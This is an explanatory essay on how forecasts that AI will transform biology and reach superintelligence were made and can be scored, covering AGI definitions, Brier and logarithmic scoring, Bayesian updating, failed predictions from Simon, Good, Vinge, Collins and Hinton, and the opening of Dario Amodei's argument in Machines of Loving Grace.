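# Predictions that AI will transform biology and lead to superintelligence: how they were made and how to check them

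## What is being predicted and how a forecast is scored

Since 2024, the heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies, along with researchers and professional forecasters, have published two predictions. One is that AI will end most disease within a decade or so. The other is that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, is only a few years away.

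Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guessed that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Those five to ten years start when what he calls "powerful AI" arrives, so anyone checking the biology forecast has to check the AI forecast first. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks on a task, and able to run in millions of copies. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that he believed it was a year or two away.

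Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts protein structures, made both predictions in one interview. According to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he said that human-level AI was five to ten years away and that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. If ending disease depends on human-level AI, this timeline leaves zero to five years to develop the treatments.

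### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg came up with it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. Neither man proposed a test for AGI, and others have since proposed their own.

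*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. One, from OpenAI's founding charter, is systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Another, used in some surveys of researchers, is machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person. A stricter version, common among forecasters who expect fast progress, requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, and must change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

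The choice of definition can change a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but their median forecast for the full automation of human labour was 2116. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" is therefore nearly meaningless unless the forecaster defines AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tries to make AGI measurable. It takes a well-educated adult as the standard, splits intelligence into ten domains from the psychology of human abilities, and adapts existing human tests to each. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Scores were very uneven across domains, with long-term memory among the worst.

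An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in the mid-1960s. It is the usual reason for expecting only a short gap between AGI and superintelligence. If AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, each generation shortens the wait for the next, but the gap could be long if chips, experiments or human approval still limit the speed of progress.

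Sarma and colleagues also separate three things a forecaster may be predicting: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it; its use in everyday products; and measurable effects on the economy or on security. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads much faster than electric motors, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so AI may not have the same lag. Still, an engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Similarly, a cure can exist in a clinical trial for years before it changes any death rate.

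### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast has an event, a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the event happened. A conditional forecast, which predicts what will follow if something else happens first, also needs a stated condition.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a test of AI systems as forecasters, includes a precisely worded question, dated July 1, 2026, about whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics release of August 13 settles it. Specifying the first estimate matters because statisticians revise growth figures for years, and a forecaster who was wrong could otherwise wait for a revision that changed the result. The forecast date matters too, because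 by July 1 the quarter was over but nobody outside the statistics office could have seen the figure.

Compare "AI will revolutionise biology". It has no date, and no event that would show it to be false. A believer can point to protein structures and declare it true already, while a doubter can point to cancer wards and declare it false. A version that somebody could resolve might run like this:

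> If an AI system passes a published test for powerful AI by the end of 2027, there is a 25% chance that the age-adjusted US cancer death rate in 2037 will be less than half the 2027 rate, according to the first figures the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes.

The 25% is invented, but there is a reason for the threshold. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. Ten more years at that pace would lower them by about 18%, which is what we would expect if AI changed nothing. So the old trend alone could not explain a halving.

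The rewritten forecast is more precise, but it covers only one disease in one country, and it would fail if a superb treatment arrived in 2036, too late to show in the figures. Sarma and colleagues see the same problem on forecasting websites, which have to choose a concrete event to represent AGI. Narrow targets are easier to meet than the broad idea, which probably makes the websites' dates earlier than those from surveys.

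A conditional forecast needs to define its condition as carefully as the event it predicts. If no powerful AI exists by the end of 2027, the forecast above is void, neither right nor wrong. That is fair, but it also lets the forecaster avoid being proved wrong for as long as people dispute whether powerful AI exists. Amodei has at least kept his definition of powerful AI consistent, repeating the 2024 version word for word in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. But the definition doesn't specify which fields are "relevant" or how to compare a machine with a Nobel laureate in each.

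Fixed definitions are rare. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind framework, grades systems by performance and generality, from "emerging" to "superhuman". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on settling disputes about whether AGI has arrived, gives the framework high marks for making generality explicit but only partial marks for preventing the criteria from shifting, because no set procedure governs how DeepMind may change the levels or the benchmarks behind them.

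Hedged wording can also make a forecast impossible to score. VentureBeat quoted Hassabis as saying in the same interview, "I think one day maybe we can cure all disease." That may be an honest account of what he believes, but no outcome could contradict it.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

Forecasts stated as probabilities are harder to grade one at a time. If someone gives an event a 30% chance, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the forecast was right. Grading many forecasts together solves this problem.

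Forecasts can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about 30 of them.

The most common single number is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes:

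BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

Two forecasters predict the same ten events, three of which happen. The first gives every event a 10% chance. Each event that happens adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the total, and each that does not adds 0.1² = 0.01. The total is 3 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01 = 2.5, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.25. The second forecaster gives every event a 30% chance, for a total of 3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09 = 2.1 and a score of 0.21. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster does better. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated on these ten events.

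The other standard measure is the logarithmic score, in its simplest form minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. It goes back to a paper of 1952 by I. J. Good, the same man who wrote about the intelligence explosion. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score and that its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. (Metaculus drops the minus sign, so that there a higher score is better.) For the ten events the two scores come out as follows, with a third forecaster who said 50% every time:

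| Probability given to each of the ten events | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

On the Brier score, the forecaster who said 10% ties with someone who knew nothing and said 50%. On the logarithmic score, the same forecaster does clearly worse, because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an extreme example, in which moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. A forecaster who said 100% and was wrong would have an infinitely bad score.

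Both measures are "strictly proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating an honest belief. Some other rules reward dishonesty. Metaculus gives the example of a rule where the score is the probability given to the true outcome, with higher better. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% scores 0.80. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit in this way.

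Calibration alone is a poor guide to a forecast's usefulness. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a papal conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help us tell who is more likely to be chosen. A second forecaster gives five front-runners, including the eventual pope, a 10% chance each and the rest about 0.5% each. This forecaster is worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% picks came true instead of one in ten, but the forecast is more useful. It also has a slightly better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first.

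A score means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is to say 50% every time, which always gives 0.25. A better one is the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster who always states the correct base rate b can expect a Brier score of b(1 − b). With b at 30% that is 0.21, the second forecaster's score above, and with b at 5% it is 0.0475. A low score may therefore show only that the questions were easy. It also matters how the forecaster could have known the base rate. In the invented example, "30%" deserves credit only if it came from past events of the same kind, and not from counting the three afterwards.

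In 2023 Metaculus defended its record on AI. Its users' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 over 64 yes-or-no questions, which critics called close to chance. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than that, on average, on a question whose true probability lies between 30% and 70%. In a simulation that assumed its users were perfectly calibrated, they still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The defence is sound, but it also means that 64 questions were too few to tell a perfectly calibrated crowd from a somewhat flawed one.

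Ten events are a small sample. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, three or more would happen about 7% of the time, so the first forecaster might have been right about the odds and unlucky. A single event gives almost no evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because if it happens, whoever gave it the highest probability always looks best.

### Learning from a forecast that is not yet due

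Forecasters of AGI are even harder to judge, because AGI would arrive only once and by most definitions has not arrived, so nobody has a record of forecasting it that could be scored. Sarma and colleagues add that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. The forecasts about disease run into the 2030s, and if we check them only when they come due, we will learn whether they were right too late for it to matter.

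The way round this is to look at events that should happen sooner if one view is right than if the other is. Suppose that people who expect fast progress gave some interim event a 40% chance of happening by the end of this year, and people who expect slow progress gave it 10%. Then it happens. The rule for updating is:

odds after = odds before × (probability on the fast view ÷ probability on the slow view)

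The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the event happens, the ratio is 40 ÷ 10 = 4, so the odds shift towards the fast view by a factor of four. A reader who started at even odds should now be at four to one, or 80%, for the fast view. One who had thought the slow view four times as likely should now be at even odds. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is 60 ÷ 90, so the odds shift towards the slow view by a factor of 1.5. The event shifts the odds more than its absence does because both groups thought it more likely not to happen.

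This is the logarithmic score in another form. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, if events are independent, the logarithmic score ranks forecasters by the probability each gave to the whole run of outcomes. In the ten-event example, the forecaster who said 30% gave the actual run a probability about 4.6 times as high as the one who said 10% did. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the one who said 30% by about 4.6 to one.

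Two events with a ratio of four each shift the odds sixteenfold if they are independent. But when both are scores on similar coding tests, the second was nearly certain once the first had happened, so most of its factor of four should not be counted.

We learn almost nothing from an event that everybody expected, even an impressive one. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Isomorphic Labs, the Google spin-off where Hassabis is applying DeepMind's protein work to drug design, hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year. Public trial registries could show whether it did. Suppose someone who believes AI will end disease had given this an 80% chance and a doubter 70%. If the trials start on time, the odds shift towards the believer by a factor of only 1.14. If they don't, the odds shift towards the doubter by a factor of 1.5. A company's first trial is weak evidence about whether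 AI will cure cancer, because companies reach first trials whether or not it will.

Those two probabilities are made up, and in practice the real ones are usually missing, so the ratio can't be calculated. Readers can still say which side an event favors, but to judge how much it should shift their view, they have to guess what probability each side would have given it. Once an event has happened, both sides tend to remember having expected it. A grader who fills in the numbers afterwards is mostly testing their own reading of the two camps. Sarma and colleagues propose useful things to watch. They argue that people should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems can finish several-week software projects on their own, or if AI largely automates more than half of AI research. It is hard to say by how much until people on both sides put a probability on each event before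 it happens.

### Where the numbers come from

Forecasters use five main methods to produce dates and probabilities, and often combine them. Extrapolation extends a measured trend, such as the length of software tasks that AI can finish, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Compute models estimate how much computing power it would take to match a reference point, often the human brain, and project when someone will be able to afford it. Scenarios describe one detailed sequence of events, so that readers can see which step they doubt. Expert judgement means collecting probabilities from researchers, practised forecasters or traders in a prediction market. Base rates are how often events of the same kind have happened before. They are a good starting point for a drug entering trials, but not much help with AGI.

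## Older predictions whose dates have passed

People have forecast human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed, as have the dates of two well-known predictions about medicine. People often drop a forecast's conditions and change its date when they repeat it, so it is worth checking the original before grading it.

### Chess, theorems and music

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave an after-dinner talk to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, and both men were among the founders of AI research. It appeared in print as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The talk, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length, made four predictions for the next ten years:

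- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

The deadline for all four predictions was late 1967. The chess prediction came true about thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The title was not at stake, but Simon and Newell had made an exception for rules that barred machines from competing.

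The predicted theorem came 29 years late, according to the mathematician Michael Beeson in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*. In 1996 EQP, a program written by Bill McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that the logician Alfred Tarski had studied but not solved. The run took eight days and produced a fifteen-line proof.

A grader could defend other dates, because Simon and Newell never specified how much of the discovery the machine had to make or who would decide whether a theorem was important. In 1966, before the deadline, a program called SAM derived an equation, and a mathematician working with it noticed that the equation answered an open question. In 1976 a computer helped prove that four colours are enough for any map, but it only checked the 1,476 cases to which mathematicians had reduced the problem. Beeson doesn't count this proof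 as fulfilling the prediction.

The music prediction is even harder to grade. Simon told his audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music that a "competent judge" had found aesthetically interesting, so he was close to predicting something that already existed. Beeson thinks computers met the standard well before the 1990s, when David Cope's programs wrote pieces that music professors could not distinguish from Bach or Mozart. The psychology prediction failed because most psychologists have never written their theories as programs, though some do.

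Simon admitted that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few". One could learn to tell the letters O and A apart, and one he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw could find proofs in logic. Others played decent checkers or knew the rudiments of chess. From these he concluded that in the "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

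This confidence came partly from a belief about chess. Muehlhauser (2016), a review of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI safety research, quotes a 1983 history saying that the first AI researchers thought anyone who understood great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. They were wrong, because Deep Blue could play chess and do nothing else. Even someone who had known in 1957 exactly when a machine would beat the champion would have learned little about when machines would match people's general abilities.

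### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when Simon included it in a book on automation, but Muehlhauser traced it to a 1960 essay. It was therefore due by 1980, or by 1985 on the usual dating, and had not come true by either year.

The forecast was wrong, but the rest of the essay makes it look less foolish. The editors of an anniversary volume had asked Simon whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. He answered with comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it. A manager who types faster than the secretary should still leave the typing to the secretary if the manager has a larger advantage at managing. Simon expected that even if machines could do any job, people would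 keep the ones where the machines' advantage was smallest, such as work on rough ground, some kinds of problem-solving, and face-to-face services.

The economist Richard Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's predictions about the division of work had held up remarkably well. The essay's famous sentence, about what machines would be able to do, was wrong, but the paragraph around it contains a good forecast of what people would be doing.

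### I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, the statistician who described the intelligence explosion, gave at least four dates for it or for the machine that would start it:

| Year of forecast | What Good predicted |
|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | 1978 |
| 1965 | More probable than not within the twentieth century |
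| 1970 | About 1994, give or take ten years |

All of these dates have passed. Over eleven years, Good moved his central guess from 1979 to 1994, so his expected wait grew by four years.

The 1965 version failed least badly because it gave a rough probability. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, its Brier score is 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast but much better than the 1 that Simon and Newell get for each flat prediction that failed.

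Good's argument for the explosion, also from 1965, starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would be left "far behind". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes this condition, but organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a collection of extracts, gives the same passage without it.

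Good's argument doesn't depend on when the first machine arrives, so the failed dates don't refute it. They show that he misjudged how hard that machine would be to build. A separate gap in the argument is that it doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. A machine that can design a better one might still take years to do it, and the result is an explosion only if each round is quicker than the last. The AI 2027 scenario is a modern attempt to estimate that speed.

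Good also linked superintelligence to the end of disease more than sixty years before Amodei and Hassabis did. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he expected medicine to make "giant strides every month" once superintelligent machines existed. He mentioned the elimination of disease only in passing, as a future cause of overpopulation.

He reasoned that most of the difficulty must lie in the stages before humans, because evolution took billions of years to produce a baby but only about a million of those years to produce the human form. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a baby would then cost many times more, and one equivalent to a baby Newton only slightly more than that. From the number of neurons in the human cortex, he put the cost at about $500 million, within a factor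 of ten either way. He conceded that machines might hit a ceiling and be merely "fantastically useful" for finding information, translating languages and writing uninspired poetry, but he thought there was probably no ceiling. An editor's note at the end of the chapter warned that some scientific problems might take even a very capable AI a long time to solve.

### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in March 2023 without anything that most people would call superhuman intelligence. Another writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after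 2030. It did not come before 2005, and the 2030 limit has not yet passed.

Vinge's forecast is better built than the earlier ones. He based it on a measured trend, the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". Hardware kept improving, but he could not work out from the trend how much would be enough. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, while a minority thought that the machines of the day might be too weak by a factor of ten billion. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky and to arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

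It will be hard to judge in 2030 whether the event Vinge forecast has happened. He listed four ways it could: superhuman computers, networks that "wake up", links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test, so on a generous reading of the third way, the forecast could have been counted as fulfilled when he made it.

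### Collecting the predictions

Researchers have tried to collect forecasts systematically, because a few famous ones might be unrepresentative. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions that two researchers had assembled for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

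They tested two popular beliefs about such forecasts. One, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. The data did not support this, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The other is that people always predict AI is about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for anyone to check the prediction during their careers. They found some support for this belief. AI was 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

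From this they concluded that experts on AI were no better than anyone else at predicting when it would arrive. The conclusion rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had a column for how the forecaster had reached the date, and one of the eight possible entries was "expert authority", which meant roughly that the prediction relied on expert intuition without further reasons. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. Several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and said that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about what the data meant.

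Grace's post includes new figures by Armstrong, which sort forecasters by what they work on:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The predictions still cluster in the new figures, but less strongly. The clustering is strong among AGI researchers and futurists, weaker among other AI researchers, and absent among everyone else, so the claim that experts and outsiders predict alike no longer holds. The new figures do not show which group is right. AGI researchers may be optimistic because they know more, or because optimists choose to work on AGI.

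AI Impacts, the research group where Grace worked, removed from the collection any duplicates, survey results and predictions about something other than general AI, leaving 65 predictions in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though there were only 13 AGI researchers and 16 others. People who made public statements gave dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, probably because people with exciting views are more likely to publish them.

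The cleaned data suggest that the pioneers were unusually optimistic. All six predictions made before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, the overall median. The probability of this happening by chance is 1.6%. The effect mostly disappears after 1980. Predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that this is weak evidence that forecasters were not responding much to events in between.

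### The genome and medicine

Francis Collins directed the US government's part of the Human Genome Project, which set out to read the complete sequence of human DNA. In a lecture published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1999, he described an imaginary 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol who, in 2010, takes a set of genetic tests, learns that he is at high risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and begins preventive treatment. In 2001, Collins and the geneticist Victor McKusick wrote in *JAMA* that by 2010 there would be predictive genetic tests for as many as a dozen common conditions. They also wrote that by 2020 there would be gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness, and that doctors would probably match cancer treatment to the molecular fingerprint of every tumour.

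The prediction for 2010 literally came true, because companies were selling tests of susceptibility to common diseases by then, but the tests weren't much use. A study of about 19,000 women, published that year, found that a score built from 101 genetic variants did not improve predictions of heart disease that already used the ordinary risk factors. Family history was a better predictor. Collins himself wrote in *Nature* in 2010 that the project had not yet directly affected the health care of most people.

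The predictions for 2020 mostly failed, though those about cancer came closest to being right. Many hospitals now sequence tumours, and some genome-targeted drugs work extremely well. But Alyson Haslam and colleagues estimated in *Annals of Oncology* in 2021 that only about 14% of US cancer patients were eligible for such a drug in 2020, and about 7% would respond to one. Diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness turned out to involve hundreds of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, and genome research did not lead to a new generation of drugs for them.

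New treatments have continued to arrive. In December 2023, US regulators approved their first therapy based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. It treats sickle cell disease, whose genetic cause scientists had known since the 1950s. The approval was a success for genetics, and it also shows how long it can take to get from knowing a disease's cause to treating it. The sequencing went faster than planned, but Collins overestimated how quickly the knowledge would lead to treatments. Amodei and Hassabis expect AI to shorten this same step.

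### The end of radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later shared a Nobel Prize for that work, told a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

His advice was wrong. In 2025, US hospitals had a shortage of radiologists, and training programmes offered a record number of places. The *New York Times* reported that May that the Mayo Clinic, one of the country's largest hospital systems, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Training in the US takes about five years after medical school, so a doctor who chose radiology in 2016 despite Hinton's advice would have entered a very good job market.

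The forecast behind the advice is harder to score. Hinton told the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI did improve quickly at finding particular things in particular kinds of scan, and regulators have cleared hundreds of AI radiology products. But a radiologist also decides which scans a patient needs, discusses the results with other doctors and takes legal responsibility for the report, and demand for scans has kept growing. Simon's 1960 essay had allowed for the possibility that a machine could become very good at part of a job while employers wanted more people to do the rest.

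### How much the failures count

The record of older AI predictions is too small and too selective to show that such predictions always fail, or that the current ones will.

Wrong forecasts are more fun to repeat than cautious ones, and some of the most repeated are of doubtful origin. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the cleaned collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew one another from 1990s mailing lists, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for MIRI gathered the original list, and other searchers might have found different forecasts.

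The one early survey, a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, found much more cautious predictions. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, they were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Muehlhauser gives the split as 27%, 32% and 42%. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong. The 50 years ran out in 2022, so a majority have now been proved wrong, but the largest group, who said more than 50 years, could still be right.

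Sceptics have a mixed record too. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that machines could not learn, while admitting that some programs already learned to play games. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of the methods then in use held up much better. Muehlhauser expected to dislike it but found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Beeson, writing in the early 2000s, thought it "not imminent" that a computer would answer a famous open question with a proof of five hundred pages. That held for about twenty years. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities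 certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

A missed date is also only weak evidence that something will never happen. Anyone who concluded in 1967 that a computer would never beat the world chess champion was wrong by 1997. Suppose a forecaster in 1965 had given human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2000, a 30% chance of arriving between 2000 and 2050, and a 10% chance of arriving later or never. When 2000 passes without it, the forecaster has to rescale the remaining 40 points to 100. The chance of arrival between 2000 and 2050 rises from 30% to 75% (30 ÷ 40), and the chance of later or never rises from 10% to 25% (10 ÷ 40). The failure should also make us trust the forecaster's method less, and how much less depends on whether people still use the same method.

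The best reply from defenders of current forecasts is that Simon and Good relied mostly on impressions, whereas we can now measure what AI does and watch it improve. Some earlier forecasters did use trends. Vinge used a hardware curve, and Muehlhauser found that the only three dated predictions in the collection between 1971 and 1992 all extrapolated computing power to the level of the human brain. But those trends measured the computing power available for AI, and the forecasters had to guess how much would be enough. Newer trends, such as the length of software tasks that AI can finish, measure what AI can do. They are also updated every few months, and Armstrong and Sotala argue that quick feedback is what experts need most and what AI forecasters had always lacked.

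I think the reply is mostly right, but it doesn't settle the matter.

Armstrong and Sotala separate progress by "grind", meaning a lot of predictable work, from progress that needs a new idea. Trends are good for forecasting grind. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, and guessed that it was probably not close to being solved. The proof came fourteen years later. That supports their view that such dates are hard to give, but it also shows that a problem that has gone unsolved for a long time may still be solved soon.

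The other difficulty is that a system can do well on a test and still be far from general intelligence. Chess programs improved measurably for decades until they beat the world champion, but the general intelligence that enthusiasts expected did not follow. Today's tests cover far more ground than chess, so the step from doing well on them to AGI is probably smaller. Forecasters still have to estimate the size of that step, because trends in test scores don't measure it.

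## Dario Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in a decade

Unlike most older forecasts, which came with a date and very little reasoning, Dario Amodei's forecast for biology comes with a long argument, and readers can check most of its steps one at a time. Amodei had worked in biology and neuroscience before he helped found Anthropic. He wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that everything in it could "very easily be wrong", and that he had no rigorous method for his list of likely cures.

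### From powerful AI to a century of progress

The argument starts with powerful AI. Amodei's full definition has six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
2. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including audio, video, a mouse and the internet, and does so with more skill than the most capable people.
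3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking questions when it needs to.
4. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or together, as people in an organisation do.

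Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and rejects two extreme views of how much it would speed up science. One is that superior intelligence would solve everything within days. The other is that a shortage of real-world data and the slowness of society limit progress so much that better thinking would add almost nothing.

To find a middle position he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and one that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Economists call the gain from one more unit of something its marginal return. Amodei asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. He names five limiting factors:

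- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence would not help much.
- Intrinsic complexity. Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are.
- Constraints from people, such as trial regulations, habits and the behaviour of governments.
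- Physical laws.

He thinks the first three matter most in biology, and that human constraints also become important once trials begin. He expects intelligence to make it possible to get around many of these limits over time, for instance through new methods for learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

Amodei's first claim about biology is that powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments, directing robots or human assistants, and inventing new methods. He stresses this because many biologists think of AI as a tool for analysing data that others have collected, and bad data would limit such a tool.

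The other claim is his estimate that more than half of biology's progress comes from major discoveries made only about once a year. Most of his examples are techniques, such as CRISPR, better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogramme a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer.

Amodei thinks more talent could produce these discoveries at least ten times as fast, and gives several reasons. The same few researchers often make more than one of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Successful projects often started small, with little support. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

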